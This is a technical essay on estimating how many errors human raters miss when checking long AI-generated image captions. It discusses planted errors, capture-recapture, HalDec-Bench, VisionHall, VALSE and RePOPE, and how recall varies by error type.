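Planted errors can also show whether paid raters are doing their job. In *Evaluation of Automatic Video Captioning Using Direct Assessment* (Graham, Awad and Smeaton, 2017), workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, watched videos of about six seconds and scored captions on a 100-point scale. Each batch of 100 captions contained at least ten hidden pairs, each consisting of a caption written by a person and a copy with a run of words replaced by words from a different video's caption. If the caption had 9 to 15 words, four were replaced.

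The researchers used a statistical test to check whether each worker scored the damaged captions reliably lower than the intact ones, and they left out the ratings of any worker who did not. Of 90 workers, 72 passed. When the researchers repeated the whole evaluation, the average scores of the captioning systems were almost identical, with a correlation above 0.99.

This is strong evidence that the method can rank captioning systems consistently, but weak evidence about recall, because the planted errors were so crude. For example, replacing four words in the invented caption "A woman pours coffee while her son reads at the table" might produce "A woman pours coffee riding a white horse at the table". A worker could give that a low score without playing the video. Hidden checks of this kind catch people who click at random, but someone who passes them may still miss that a caption calls a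 brown jacket red. To test for that, a project would have to plant errors as subtle as the ones it needs workers to catch.

A test of individual raters would need many planted errors. A rater who catches 7 of 10 could have a true recall from about 40% to 89% (95% confidence interval). For a rater who catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%. Ten planted errors can identify someone who isn't trying, but they are too few to distinguish a good rater from an average one.

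Projects can use the share of planted errors that raters catch to estimate how many natural errors remain. Suppose raters catch 80% of the planted errors and also flag 40 natural ones. If they catch natural errors at the same rate, there were 40/0.8 = 50 in total and 10 remain in the text. But if they catch only half of the natural errors, there were 80 in total and 40 remain, four times as many as the 80% rate implies.

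### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Capture-recapture estimation does without planted errors and uses the overlap between two raters' findings. Ecologists use it to count fish: they catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of the next catch carries a mark. For captions, suppose two raters check the same batch without consulting each other. Rater A finds 30 real errors and rater B finds 24, with 18 in common, so together they have found 36. B caught 18 of A's 30 errors, or 60%. If B's recall is also 60% for the errors that A missed, then B's 24 errors are 60% of the total:

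total errors ≈ (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

About 40 errors exist, and 4 remain unseen. Because these numbers are small, the true total could be anywhere from 36 to about 45 by chance alone.

False alarms distort the estimate, so someone has to remove them first. If three of each rater's findings were false alarms, and none of those were among the 18 in common, the estimate would drop to (27 × 21)/18, or about 32. The project also needs a rule for deciding when two raters have marked the same error. With the original counts, a stricter rule that left only 15 matches would raise the estimate to 48.

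A more serious problem is that raters miss the same kinds of errors. If the batch contained another 20 errors in print too small for either rater to read, their findings would not change and the estimate would still be 40. But the true total would be 60, and both raters would have missed 24 errors.

The estimate is also too low when some errors are merely harder than others. Let p be the chance that a rater catches a particular error, and suppose that it is the same for both raters but varies between errors. On average, the method then gives roughly

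estimated total ≈ true total × (mean of p)² / (mean of p²)

The mean of the squares is larger than the square of the mean whenever p varies, so the estimate falls short. Take 40 easy errors that each rater catches 90% of the time and 40 hard ones that each catches 20% of the time. Each rater finds about 44 errors, with 34 in common. The formula gives a total of 57 and suggests that 3 errors remain, when in fact 26 do. (The bias can run the other way if raters have different strengths. When one mainly checks colours and the other mainly checks numbers, they have few errors in common and the estimate is too high.)

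The noun-swap experiment can be used to test capture-recapture on real raters, because Shekhar and colleagues planted all 493 errors themselves. For most of these errors, their published percentages show how many of the three raters caught them. If only two of the three raters, chosen at random, had checked each caption, both would have caught about 415 of the errors. Capture-recapture would then have given an estimate of 2 or 3 errors missed by both, but the true number would have been between 9 and 27. Some of those were debatable, like the laptop and its keyboard, but the estimate was too low even for short captions with simple errors.

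## Multi-rater records of errors in long image captions

Nobody has a complete list of the errors that models make in long captions, so raters can't be scored against one. The best substitute is a project in which several people checked the same text. If the second or third person keeps finding errors that the first one passed, a single rater must be missing a lot. HalDec-Bench, Saito and colleagues' benchmark for error detectors, is one of the largest records of this kind.

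### How HalDec-Bench got its labels

Ten vision-language models wrote captions for up to about 2,000 images each, and annotators labelled every sentence "correct", "incorrect" or "unknown". This produced about 93,000 labelled sentences, excluding the unknowns. Another 11,000 came from the reverse task, in which image generators tried to follow a written description, bringing the total to about 104,000.

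The researchers first gave five annotators a pilot of 100 images, checked all the labels, and dropped anyone whose labels weren't good enough. Each of the remaining "trusted" annotators then labelled 1,000 to 2,000 images. The researchers checked the work about every 200 images, and annotators had to redo any inadequate batch before continuing. Several rounds of voting followed, in which trusted annotators' votes counted more.

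The researchers manually reviewed any sentence that received one "incorrect" vote from a trusted annotator or two from any annotators. Saito and colleagues justify this by saying that errors are harder to detect reliably than correctness. The reasoning seems sound, because an annotator who votes "incorrect" has usually noticed a particular mismatch, whereas one who votes "correct" may have checked every detail or just skimmed.

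An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 sentences are wrong and that three raters check every sentence independently. Each rater catches 60% of the wrong sentences and also flags 5% of the correct ones.

| A sentence goes to review if it is flagged by | Wrong sentences reviewed (of 150) | Correct sentences reviewed (of 850) |
|---|---|---|
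| At least two of the three raters | 97 | 6 |
| The one trusted rater, or both of the others | 112 | 45 |
| Any of the three raters (all trusted) | 140 | 121 |

With these numbers, 27% of the sentences that one rater flags and two accept are wrong, and a majority vote would accept all of these sentences. (Majority votes also failed to help the students who labelled blood cells for Epping and colleagues.) Under the most cautious rule, which is to check every sentence that any rater flags, the researchers have to look at 261 sentences instead of 103, and they still miss the 10 wrong sentences that all three raters accepted. The real number of missed sentences would probably be higher, since raters tend to overlook the same things.

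Saito and colleagues do not report how many sentences their rule sent to review or how many labels the researchers then changed, so readers cannot calculate a single annotator's recall from their work. They thought the rule was necessary even for annotators who had passed a pilot and regular audits, which suggests that one annotator often accepted an error that another had seen.

### What 97% accuracy means for recall

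As a final test, the researchers drew 100 images at random and checked the labels of all 539 sentences themselves. They judged 97% of the labels to be right, which leaves about 16 wrong. But about 85% of the captions' sentences are correct, so labelling every sentence "correct" would be about 85% accurate.

The recall depends on what kind of mistakes the 16 were. At the average rate, about 81 of the 539 sentences would be labeled "incorrect". If all 16 were errors that the whole process had missed, 97 sentences were wrong and 81 of them, or 84%, were labeled "incorrect". If all 16 were false alarms, only 65 sentences were wrong and all of them were labeled "incorrect".

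Wrong labels could distort the results more for captions with few errors. The next table assumes that 30 of every 1,000 labels are wrong for every model. The audit was too small to test this assumption.

| Captions by | Sentences labelled "incorrect" per 1,000 | Recall if all 30 wrong labels are missed errors | Recall if half of them are |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 266 | 90% | 94% |
| All ten models | 150 | 83% | 90% |
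| GPT-5 | 65 | 68% | 77% |

In the sample, 16 of 539 labels were wrong, but given sampling error, the true share could be from about 2% to 5%. If it were 5%, worst-case recall would fall to 75% for all ten models and 57% for GPT-5.

Missed errors may have made up most of the 16, because the researchers had already reviewed sentences with enough votes for "incorrect", which should have removed many false alarms, but had not done the same for sentences that nobody flagged. Some false alarms remained, however. In *GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026), annotators worked through sentences that HalDec-Bench had labelled "incorrect", explaining each error and drawing a box around the part of the image that showed it. A reviewer corrected their work, and some of the sentences ended up in a category called "no hallucination". The true recall is therefore probably between the last two columns of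 the table, if the audit was accurate.

That condition is a weak point, because the auditors had also settled the doubtful labels. If they had misread an image once, they could easily misread it again. Gao and colleagues also couldn't find missed errors, because they only checked sentences already labeled "incorrect". A better audit would give a few thousand "correct" sentences to new people and require them to point to the evidence for each detail.

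All of these figures describe a process with screening, batch audits, votes and expert review. One annotator working alone presumably catches less.

### Labels for parts of sentences

Saito and colleagues based their three labels on an older, finer scheme. In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023), Gunjal, Yin and Bas built a dataset called M-HalDetect from 16,000 descriptions by InstructBLIP, an early vision-language model, with four descriptions for each of 4,000 photographs. Ten annotators divided the sentences into segments and marked each as accurate, inaccurate, analysis (subjective interpretation) or unsure. If a caption said that a chalkboard offering soup for $6 gave the street a cosy feel, an annotator could mark the price as inaccurate and the cosy feel as analysis.

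When a sentence had many segments, annotators could leave a few words unmarked, and these counted as accurate. This saves time on phrases such as "the image features", but a wrong word the annotator never noticed gets the same label as a word they carefully checked. The instructions in *ZINA* (2025) have a similar weakness. Annotators click on the words they think are wrong and assign them one of six error types, so they may never have compared an unclicked word with the image.

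To qualify, M-HalDetect's annotators had to reach 85% accuracy on example tasks in a training course. About 30% of InstructBLIP's text was inaccurate. If the examples had the same error rate, a candidate could miss half of the inaccurate segments, get everything else right and still pass with exactly 85%. With GPT-5's captions, a candidate could pass the same test by labelling every sentence "correct". A pass mark for overall accuracy therefore has to rise as models improve or, better, the test should have separate pass marks for recall and false alarms.

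### Fewer errors, and harder ones

HalDec-Bench also gives an idea of how much a rater has to read to find one error. The last two columns here follow from its error rates and caption lengths:

| Captioning model | Release | Sentences with an error | Sentences read per faulty sentence | Faulty sentences per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | November 2023 | 26.6% | 4 | 2.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | January 2024 | 19.1% | 5 | 1.3 |
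| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 8.2% | 12 | 0.5 |
| Llama-4 | April 2025 | 14.8% | 7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.5% | 15 | 0.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | November 2025 | 7.6% | 13 | 0.4 |

The decline isn't steady. The last two models have fewer than 2,500 sentences each, so the difference between them could be chance. Two more models, Gemma-3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, had rates of 9.9% and 7.8%, but only one annotator labelled their captions, so these rates may be too low. If that annotator caught 70% of the errors and raised no false alarms, the true rate for the larger Qwen model would be 11%, about the same as the recorded rate for a smaller Qwen model whose captions went through the full process.

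The same reasoning applies to the whole table, because a recorded error rate depends on how many errors the checkers caught. If they caught 95% of ShareGPT's errors but only 75% of GPT-5's, the true rates would be 28% and just under 9%, so most of the improvement would still be real.

ShareGPT's captions average almost nine sentences, and GPT-5's are half as long. If errors were spread at random, about 7% of ShareGPT's captions would be free of errors, compared with about 74% of GPT-5's. A rater checking GPT-5's captions one by one would typically approve several in a row before reaching a faulty one. In search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets appear less often. Newer models probably make errors even more rarely.

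The errors have also become smaller. The 30% figure for InstructBLIP is a share of the text, while the table gives shares of sentences and counts a sentence as wrong if it contains even one wrong word. The improvement since 2023 is therefore larger than a comparison of 30% with 6.5% suggests. Gunjal and colleagues found few sentences that were only partly inaccurate, so an annotator could often reject a whole sentence. In one HalDec-Bench example, by contrast, a model describes a deep-dish pizza on a metal plate with one slice "partially" removed, and the annotators marked only the word "partially" as wrong. A rater could see the gap in the pizza and still approve that sentence.

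Evidence from AI checkers suggests that stronger models' errors are harder to recognise. Saito and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro score sentences from 0 to 100 for how well they matched the image. They calculated how often it would score a randomly chosen correct sentence above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The result was 87% for captions by CogVLM (an older open model), 81% for GPT-4o and 76% for GPT-5. Mislabelled sentences could produce such a drop, because when real errors are rare, correct sentences mislabelled as wrong make up a larger share of the "incorrect" labels. But CogVLM's error rate of 8.5% is almost the same as GPT-4o's, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain the gap between those two. It is unclear whether people also find these errors harder to recognise.

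Error rates also varied within a caption, and for most of the captioning models they were highest in the second to fourth sentences. The first sentence had the fewest errors, probably because it is usually a general summary such as "The image shows a cat lying on a bed". The rate fell after the sixth sentence, which the researchers attribute to closing remarks about the overall mood. Raters who read every sentence with equal care would spend much of their effort on the sentences least likely to contain errors. It would make sense to slow down after the opening summary, where the caption begins to list colours, positions and actions.

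This pattern could partly reflect the annotators' attention rather than the true error rate. They may have missed more errors towards the end of a long caption because they were tired, and more in the opening sentence because they tended to trust it. The AI detectors in the study also favoured early sentences, whether or not they were correct, even though the detectors received each sentence separately. Researchers could test this explanation by giving annotators the same sentences in random order and checking whether the opening and closing sentences still have low recorded error rates.

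### What a second reader finds

A more direct way to estimate what one reader misses is to have a second reader go over the corrected text. Suppose the first reader corrects *a* errors and the second corrects another *b*. If both have the same recall, the second finds the same share of the remaining errors as the first found of the original ones, so

recall of one reader ≈ 1 − b/a

total errors ≈ a²/(a − b)

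If the first reader corrected 100 errors and the second corrected 30, each reader's recall would be about 70%. The text would have contained about 143 errors, and about 13 would remain.

As with capture-recapture, this recall estimate is probably too high, because the errors left for the second reader are the harder ones. In the earlier example of 40 easy and 40 hard errors, the first reader would correct 44 and the second about 10, so the formula would give a recall of 77% instead of the true 55%. The second reader also sees a cleaner text, which may make them more reluctant to report errors.

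Still, even an optimistic estimate would be valuable, but the two counts don't seem to have been published for the best-known datasets of dense captions. *ImageInWords* (Garg, Burns and colleagues, 2024) came close to providing them. Up to three annotators worked on each description in turn, starting from a model's draft, and every annotator after the first could see the previous person's version. However, the instructions encouraged these later annotators to add details and to remove only obvious errors.

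Garg and colleagues then compared the wording of successive versions using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words or short phrases that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. Once it reached 0.8, they reduced the number of rounds. But this measure is weak evidence about errors. If the next annotator replaced 13 wrong words with right ones in a description with 120 different words, the similarity, counting single words, would be about 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if the annotator added 30 new words and corrected nothing. To get the missing counts, someone would have to separate corrections from additions in the saved versions.

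*DOCCI* (Onoe, Rane and colleagues, 2024) is a set of almost 15,000 descriptions that people wrote from scratch, averaging 136 words. For a second error check, a model answered questions about each description's details, and the researchers reviewed descriptions with details for which the model's answers had low confidence. This check could therefore miss a wrong detail that the model accepted with high confidence.

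Later readers did find problems in these descriptions. Onoe and colleagues had people compare the details of 100 finished descriptions with the original photographs, and the average score was 91.7 out of 100. An average description contains about 49 details by an automatic count, so roughly four per description went unconfirmed. Some of those probably went unconfirmed because the question was badly worded or the person answering it made a mistake.

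*ImageInWords* also produced new descriptions of 100 *DOCCI* photographs and had raters compare them with the old ones. The raters found the new description more accurate in 47% of cases and the old one more accurate in 12%. This suggests that many of the old descriptions still contained errors after *DOCCI*'s own checks, although the comparison can't show how many.

Some newer projects rely mostly on a single reader. In *DreamRealm* (2026), 12 professional annotators judged whether a model's response fitted an edited image, and discarded the cases they were unsure about. They got through 500 responses an hour, or about one every seven seconds. One person judged each response, and a second check covered 10% of them. If an annotator failed this check, someone else redid that annotator's share of the work.

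Having second readers check 10% of responses would be enough to estimate the first readers' recall if projects published the results. In a set of 20,000 responses of which 5% are wrong, the check would cover about 100 wrong ones, enough to estimate recall to within about 10 percentage points. But the second readers would have to spend much more than seven seconds on each response, or they would miss many of the same errors.

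## Which types of visual error raters miss

A rater who catches 70% of all errors might catch nearly every wrong colour but hardly any wrong counts. If project managers knew which types their raters miss, they could ask a second reader to check only for those. Several datasets sort errors by type, but they contain only errors that somebody noticed.

### Flag shares and miss rates

One of these datasets is VisionHall, which Wada, Matsuda and colleagues built for *ZINA*. It contains 6,854 descriptions of 4,759 images by twelve models, averaging 174 words. The 211 annotators came from a public crowdsourcing platform, and the researchers threw out responses that looked suspicious. The errors that the annotators flagged divide up like this:

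| Type of error | All twelve models | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object (a dog for a cat) | 41.6% | 30.1% | 40.4% | 27.3% |
| Attribute (a blue bicycle for a red one) | 31.1% | 34.7% | 36.7% | 33.8% |
| Number | 10.5% | 10.0% | 6.2% | 9.8% |
| Relation (left for right) | 9.1% | 8.2% | 7.3% | 11.4% |
| Fact (the wrong named person or place) | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
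| Text (a misread sign) | 3.2% | 12.3% | 8.6% | 15.0% |

It is tempting to conclude that raters are good at spotting wrong objects and bad at spotting wrong numbers. But these are shares of flags, not miss rates. For any type of error,

flags = false claims × recall + true claims × false-alarm rate

Annotators flagged about three times as many wrong attributes as wrong numbers. Leaving false alarms aside, very different situations could produce that ratio:

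| | Errors in the text | Recall | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, if models get them wrong more often | 375 | 80% | 300 |
| Numbers, if models get them wrong less often | 125 | 80% | 100 |
| Attributes, if raters see them more easily | 400 | 75% | 300 |
| Numbers, if raters overlook most of them | 400 | 25% | 100 |

The figure in the text row depends heavily on which models are included. Misread text makes up 3% of the flags overall but 12% for GPT-4o. It is more likely that the older models in the set seldom quoted signs than that annotators read signs better when GPT-4o wrote the caption.

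*ZINA* does not report agreement or human accuracy for each error type, so VisionHall cannot provide miss rates by type. Other breakdowns have the same limitation, including Yu and colleagues' breakdown of raters' corrections in *RLHF-V*. The breakdowns are also hard to compare because their categories differ. *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026) reports that 44.1% of the marked passages in the English training data of SHEEP, the dataset by Mickus and colleagues, are "mischaracterization" and 40.4% are "invention". If a model calls a taxi a bus, VisionHall classes this as an object error, but Mickus and colleagues class it as a mischaracterization because the vehicle exists.

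AI detectors trained on human labels can also miss the types of error that annotators overlook. ZINA is a detector that Wada and colleagues trained on these labels. One model lists the words it takes to be wrong, and a second reviews each one and suggests a correction. ZINA's F1 score against the human labels was 45 out of 100, compared with 29 for GPT-4o. Both also received a person's description of the image, which helped a lot, since GPT-4o scored 27 with the description but not the image. Wada and colleagues say that ZINA often flags too few errors and suspect that the reviewing model is too cautious. Gaps in the labels could have the same effect. If annotators overlooked many wrong counts, ZINA learned to accept them.

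### The nearest thing to detection rates

*VALSE*, in which workers chose between a right and a wrong caption, comes closest to measuring how well people recognise each type of error. The last column below is calculated from the published shares of items on which all three workers, or at least two, chose only the right caption.

| What the researchers changed | All three workers right | Average worker right |
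|---|---|---|
| A noun | 81% | 90–92% |
| Whether something is there at all | 77% | 89–90% |
| Who does what to whom | 73% | 85–88% |
| A count (true number four or more, wrong number three or less) | 69% | 84–87% |
| A count (both numbers three or less) | 64% | 81–85% |
| One or several | 62% | 77–82% |
| A count (any numbers) | 60% | 78–82% |
| An action | 55% | 74–79% |
| A position | 52% | 76–80% |

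Workers saw the differing words in bold, so these figures don't show how often people catch errors in ordinary checking. The figures also reflect some carelessness and some faulty items. The 63 workers earned five cents per item and had qualified by choosing the right caption at least 70% of the time. The order of the error types is still informative, and workers did almost as badly on actions as on positions. Zhu and colleagues' reading experiment, which used only clear errors, found smaller differences between types.

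No study seems to have published what share of each type of error raters find in long model captions. A simple experiment would give different raters altered versions of the same checked caption. If the caption mentions three red cups on a shelf, for example, the versions could say four cups, blue cups, or cups under the shelf. Changing the same object each time would keep one type of error from seeming harder to find just because it involved smaller objects. The experiment would need about 290 errors of each type to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between detection rates of 70% and 80%, and more if most of the errors came from the same few images.

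*HalLoc* (2025) already provides some of the material for testing which types of error raters miss. It contains planted errors sorted into objects, attributes, relationships and scenes. Six workers looked at a sample with the errors marked and confirmed 91% of them as real. Giving the same texts to raters without the marks would show what share of each type they catch, although even a perfect rater would score only about 91% unless someone first removed the planted errors that aren't real.

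For natural errors, a project could apply capture-recapture to each type separately, though the estimates of recall would still tend to be too high.

### Invented objects

A rater can confirm at a glance that an object is in an image, but may have to search the whole image and decide when to stop looking before concluding that it is missing. Vision is blurry outside the centre of gaze, and people partly rely on what usually belongs in such a scene. A rater checking a restaurant photograph may accept a model's claim that it shows cutlery without having seen any.

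Models tend to invent plausible details. Saito and colleagues paired sentences from captions with random, unrelated images and measured the probability that the language model inside Llama-4 assigned to each sentence. The false sentences were more probable than the true ones, so an invented object is often something a rater would expect to see.

Raters get several chances to notice an invented object. Wada and colleagues point out that a model that mentions apples where there are none may go on to describe where they lie. A rater who missed the apples in the first sentence may look for them when the caption places them next to a jug. These repeated mentions also distort the share of errors assigned to each type, because annotators can mark the same mistake as one object error or as an object error plus a relation error.

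### Counts

People can tell the number of objects at a glance only when there are about four or fewer, an ability psychologists call subitizing. For larger numbers, they have to either count, which takes roughly a quarter to a third of a second per item even in simple displays, or estimate, with errors that grow with the number. A rater who doesn't count the people in an image therefore cannot tell whether there are eleven or twelve.

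This limit explains little of the *VALSE* results. When both the true and the wrong number were three or less, workers should have been almost perfect, but all three workers chose the right caption only 64% of the time. They did slightly better when the true number was four or more and the wrong one was three or less, probably because the two numbers were often further apart. Many failures with small numbers must therefore have had other causes, such as carelessness or doubt about whether to count a reflection or a person cut off by the edge of the picture.

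One VisionHall description mentions eight ticket machines in a row that extends into a blurred background. The annotations treat "eight" as an error, and ZINA's suggested correction is "at least eight". A second rater could reasonably have accepted the number.

Wrong numbers also rarely sound wrong. In *VALSE*, the text-only model GPT-2 picked the right position 75% of the time but did no better than guessing at picking the right count. A rater who skims for odd phrases will therefore find few wrong counts. AI checkers may not help much either, since Saito and colleagues found them weak on numbers and on which way things face.

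### Positions and left-right orientation

To check where one object is relative to another, a rater has to find both, choose a point of view and compare their positions. People are slower and less accurate at judging left and right than above and below. Captions can also be ambiguous, since "to the left of the woman" can mean the viewer's left or hers.

*Visual Spatial Reasoning* (2022) provides the best evidence on how often people disagree about spatial relations in images. Annotators wrote short captions, some true and some false, such as "The potted plant is at the right side of the bench", and at least three other people judged each one. All of them agreed with the original label for 69% of the captions. In a review of 100 disputed cases, about 30 came from mistakes and the rest were ambiguous.

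If 31% of captions were disputed and 30% of those disputes came from a mistake, somebody made a visible mistake on about 9% of captions. Each caption had about four judgements, including the original label, so only 2 or 3% of single judgements were mistaken. This estimate leaves out mistakes that everyone shared. After the researchers removed the most disputed captions, two new annotators judged 500 of the rest and were right 95.4% of the time. People therefore seem able to judge positions well when they check one clear claim at a time. Ambiguous items are probably a large part of why the *VALSE* figure for positions is low.

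People disagreed most about vague relations such as "near" and those that depend on which way an object faces, such as "in front of", and least about parts and containers, as in "inside". Of 616 true statements about left and right, 84% were true only from the viewer's perspective, 11% only from the object's, and 5% from both. Statements true only from the object's perspective were more common when the caption mentioned a person (16%) than when it didn't (9%).

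Annotators were told to accept a caption if it was true from either the viewer's or the subject's point of view. This is fair to the writer, but it makes some left-right errors impossible to flag. If a woman faces the camera with a dog on her left, the dog is to her right from the viewer's point of view. Even a careful rater would have to accept a caption that put the dog on either side, including one from a model that had confused left and right. Captioning instructions would be better if they specified one point of view.

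### Colours, materials and other attributes

People can see a colour correctly but attribute it to the wrong object. The psychologist Anne Treisman and her co-workers showed in the early 1980s that people who glimpse several coloured letters sometimes report the colour of one with the shape of another. This is called a feature binding error. It mostly happens when people have too little time or are attending to something else, so a rater who looks directly at a jacket will rarely make it. A rater who takes in a crowded scene at once is more likely to see red and two jackets, and approve "two women in red jackets" when the jackets are not both red.

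Lighting can make colors ambiguous. In 2015, millions of people argued about whether a dress in a photograph was blue and black or white and gold. Materials are even harder to judge, because a photograph may not show whether a table is wood or plastic with a printed grain. Looking more carefully doesn't settle such cases, so guidelines need an "unknown" label for them.

Wrong attributes were the most common type of error for many of the models that Saito and colleagues studied. Dense captions contain many adjectives, so models have many chances to get one wrong, but raters may also notice wrong colours easily. A single recall figure for attributes would not show how often raters catch wrong colours, because they might catch nearly all of those but few wrong materials. The category is also broad. VisionHall groups colour, size and shape together, and Saito and colleagues include actions as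 well.

### Misread text

People can read small print only where they look directly, and skilled readers recognise familiar words without checking every letter. This is why writers overlook their own typing errors. Raters may similarly miss an error in how a caption quotes a sign, because they have already read the caption and expect the sign to match it.

In one VisionHall image, a small sign on a bookshop door reads "Éditions aden", but the model wrote "Éditions xeno". Both are plausible publisher names, and nothing else in the picture reveals the error, so the rater has to enlarge the sign and compare the letters. If the print is legible, this check gives a definite answer, which many disputes about positions or materials lack.

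Most of the models that Saito and colleagues tested made more errors on images in their "text" and "illustration" categories than on pictures of buildings or scenery. Those errors may not be misreadings, but such images would be a sensible place to start a separate check that only compares the words a model quotes with the words in the image.

### How bad an error seems

Raters may see an error and still not flag it because it seems trivial. In *Gradations of Error Severity in Automatic Image Descriptions*, van Miltenburg, Lu and colleagues (2020) measured how harshly people judge different errors. They showed 61 Chinese speakers seven photographs, each with a correct description and four wrong versions that each differed from it by one character. A man in a yellow shirt became a woman, a boy, a man in a purple shirt or a man in a yellow coat. Participants scored each wrong version from 0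 (worst) to 100.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, ran a similar experiment in a laboratory with 25 students. Participants compared a wrong description either with the image or with a correct description, never with both. The researchers did not tell them that the descriptions contained errors. The average scores from the two experiments were as follows (those for 2025 are estimates from a statistical model):

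| Wrong detail | 2020, image and correct text | 2025, image only | 2025, correct text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 41 | 25 | 26 |
| Colour of clothing | 37 | 33 | 38 |
| Type of clothing | 46 | 53 | 59 |
| Age | 51 | 53 | 51 |

People judged wrong colours and genders most harshly in both experiments. Seeing the image made errors in colour and type of clothing seem about 6 points worse but hardly changed the scores for gender and age. In *Gradations of error severity in Automatic Image Descriptions in English*, Heracleous (2022) repeated the 2020 experiment with English speakers and also found that severity depends on the type of error.

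Van Miltenburg and colleagues had expected people to penalise wrong colours less than wrong garments, because colour words are vague and colour matters less to a garment's function. They now suspect that people penalise wrong colours because those errors are obvious at a glance, and wrong genders because gender matters socially. Sun and colleagues found that participants judged gender and colour errors faster than the others, which fits this idea. But both experiments used fewer than ten photographs, and the changes were deliberately blatant. People might penalise a subtler error, such as calling a red jacket orange, much less.

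Neither experiment measured whether people would find the errors unprompted, but severity could still be linked to flagging in two ways. Errors that stand out may both seem worse and be easier to find, in which case severity only reflects how visible an error is. Or raters may notice a minor error and decide that it isn't worth flagging. Suppose a rater notices 90% of wrong colours and 90% of wrong garments, but flags 95% of the colours they notice and only 70% of the garments. Recall, the share of all errors that get flagged, is then about 86% for colours and 63% for garments, even though the rater noticed both equally often.

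The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Zooming in helps raters with errors they don't see, but not with errors they see and accept, such as confusing a coat with a shirt. To address the second kind, a project could ask raters to first mark every claim as true or false, and then separately rate how serious each error is. If raters then caught wrong garments as often as wrong colours, they had already been seeing the wrong garments but letting them pass.

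## Relabelling studies and images with no single right answer

When two raters disagree about a claim, one of them may be wrong. A rater who overlooks a bicycle behind a van might accept "there are no bicycles in the street", but will change their mind as soon as someone points out the wheel. In other cases the picture doesn't settle the question. If a caption says that one of the women outside a bakery owns it, zooming in won't show whether she does. Blur, hidden objects and vague words such as "crowded" also leave questions that a second look can't answer.

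### Telling mistakes from open questions

Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, studied about 45,000 questions about images. Blind people had asked two thirds of them about photographs they took with their phones, and sighted crowdworkers had written the rest. Each question had ten answers that were not all identical. For each question, five new workers ticked every reason that applied from a list of nine reasons why answers might differ. A reason counted if at least two workers chose it.

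Ambiguity applied to 81.3% of the questions, different levels of detail ("plane" and "Boeing") to 72.9%, and synonyms to 68.3%. Poor image quality applied to 23.8% of the blind people's questions but 2.6% of the others. "Spam", meaning a bad answer to a simple question, applied to 1.1%.

These results can't show that people rarely make mistakes, because the list of causes had no option for an honest mistake. An earlier study of the same problem, *Visual Question* (2016), did include human mistakes. Someone who sees ten different answers may also be quick to call the question ambiguous. Synonyms and levels of detail matter much less when a rater only has to accept or reject a claim, since "plane" and "Boeing" can both be true.

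The share of images on which raters disagree is also a poor guide to ambiguity. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) used a set of 10,000 tiny photographs that 51 people each sorted into ten categories, such as cat or truck. Everyone agreed on only 35.7% of the photographs. But if every photograph were clear and each person made a mistake 2% of the time, all 51 would agree on about 36% of them (0.98⁵¹ ≈ 0.36). The kinds of mistakes people made are better evidence of ambiguity. They tended to mix up similar animals, such as deer and horses, so at least some of the disagreement came from the pictures and not from random key presses.

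Asking raters how sure they are doesn't separate the causes of disagreement well either. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues had five people judge 225 claims as true, false or undecided, first against a caption and later against the photograph it described. The claims came from an earlier dataset, where all of them were labelled undecided from the caption alone. When raters moved from caption to photograph, disagreement fell for 63 claims but rose for 85. When the five split three to two over a photograph, their average confidence was still 4.8 out of 6, compared with 5.4 when they were unanimous.

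Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of annotators' written explanations for claims where the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 157 pairs, the annotator had kept the same label for a different reason. Two raters who both accept a claim may likewise be relying on different evidence, and one of them may have misread theirs.

### RePOPE

POPE is a popular benchmark for testing whether models invent objects. Models answer questions about whether a given object is in a photograph. The 500 photographs come from MSCOCO, a large collection in which annotators marked 80 kinds of objects. The answer key comes from those annotations. Each photograph has three questions with the answer "yes" and three with the answer "no". The benchmark has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects were chosen.

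Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people look at all 500 photographs again and agree on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question:

| Original label | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", object chosen at random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", common object | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", object that often appears with those in the picture | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
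| "No", all versions | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most wrong "yes" labels came from look-alikes, such as parsley marked as broccoli or a scooter marked as a motorcycle. When a "no" label was wrong, the original annotators had usually missed something inconspicuous, such as a person behind glass or a thin stripe of carrot in coleslaw. In the ambiguous cases, the answer depended on what the category includes. For example, some annotators had counted a teddy bear as a bear and others had not.

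Overall, ambiguous labels outnumbered wrong ones by about three to two, a smaller margin than among the disputed captions in *Visual Spatial Reasoning*.

The percentages in the table have different bases, so they can't be compared directly to tell whether annotators invent objects more often than they overlook them. A photograph may lack up to 77 of the 80 kinds of objects, so a miss rate of 0.3% for random objects means about 0.2 overlooked kinds per photograph. Each photograph also had at least three "yes" labels, of which about 2.3 were right. That would put the annotators' recall at roughly 90% or higher, but this is a very rough estimate because the 0.3% rests on only four or five questions.

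The corrections reshuffled the ranking of 17 models. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The larger model had missed 254 of 1,500 objects according to the original key, but only 78 according to the corrected one. It answered "yes" less often, and under the original key it lost points for not reporting objects that were absent or debatable. The rankings changed so much partly because only 1.4 points had separated the first and twelfth models.

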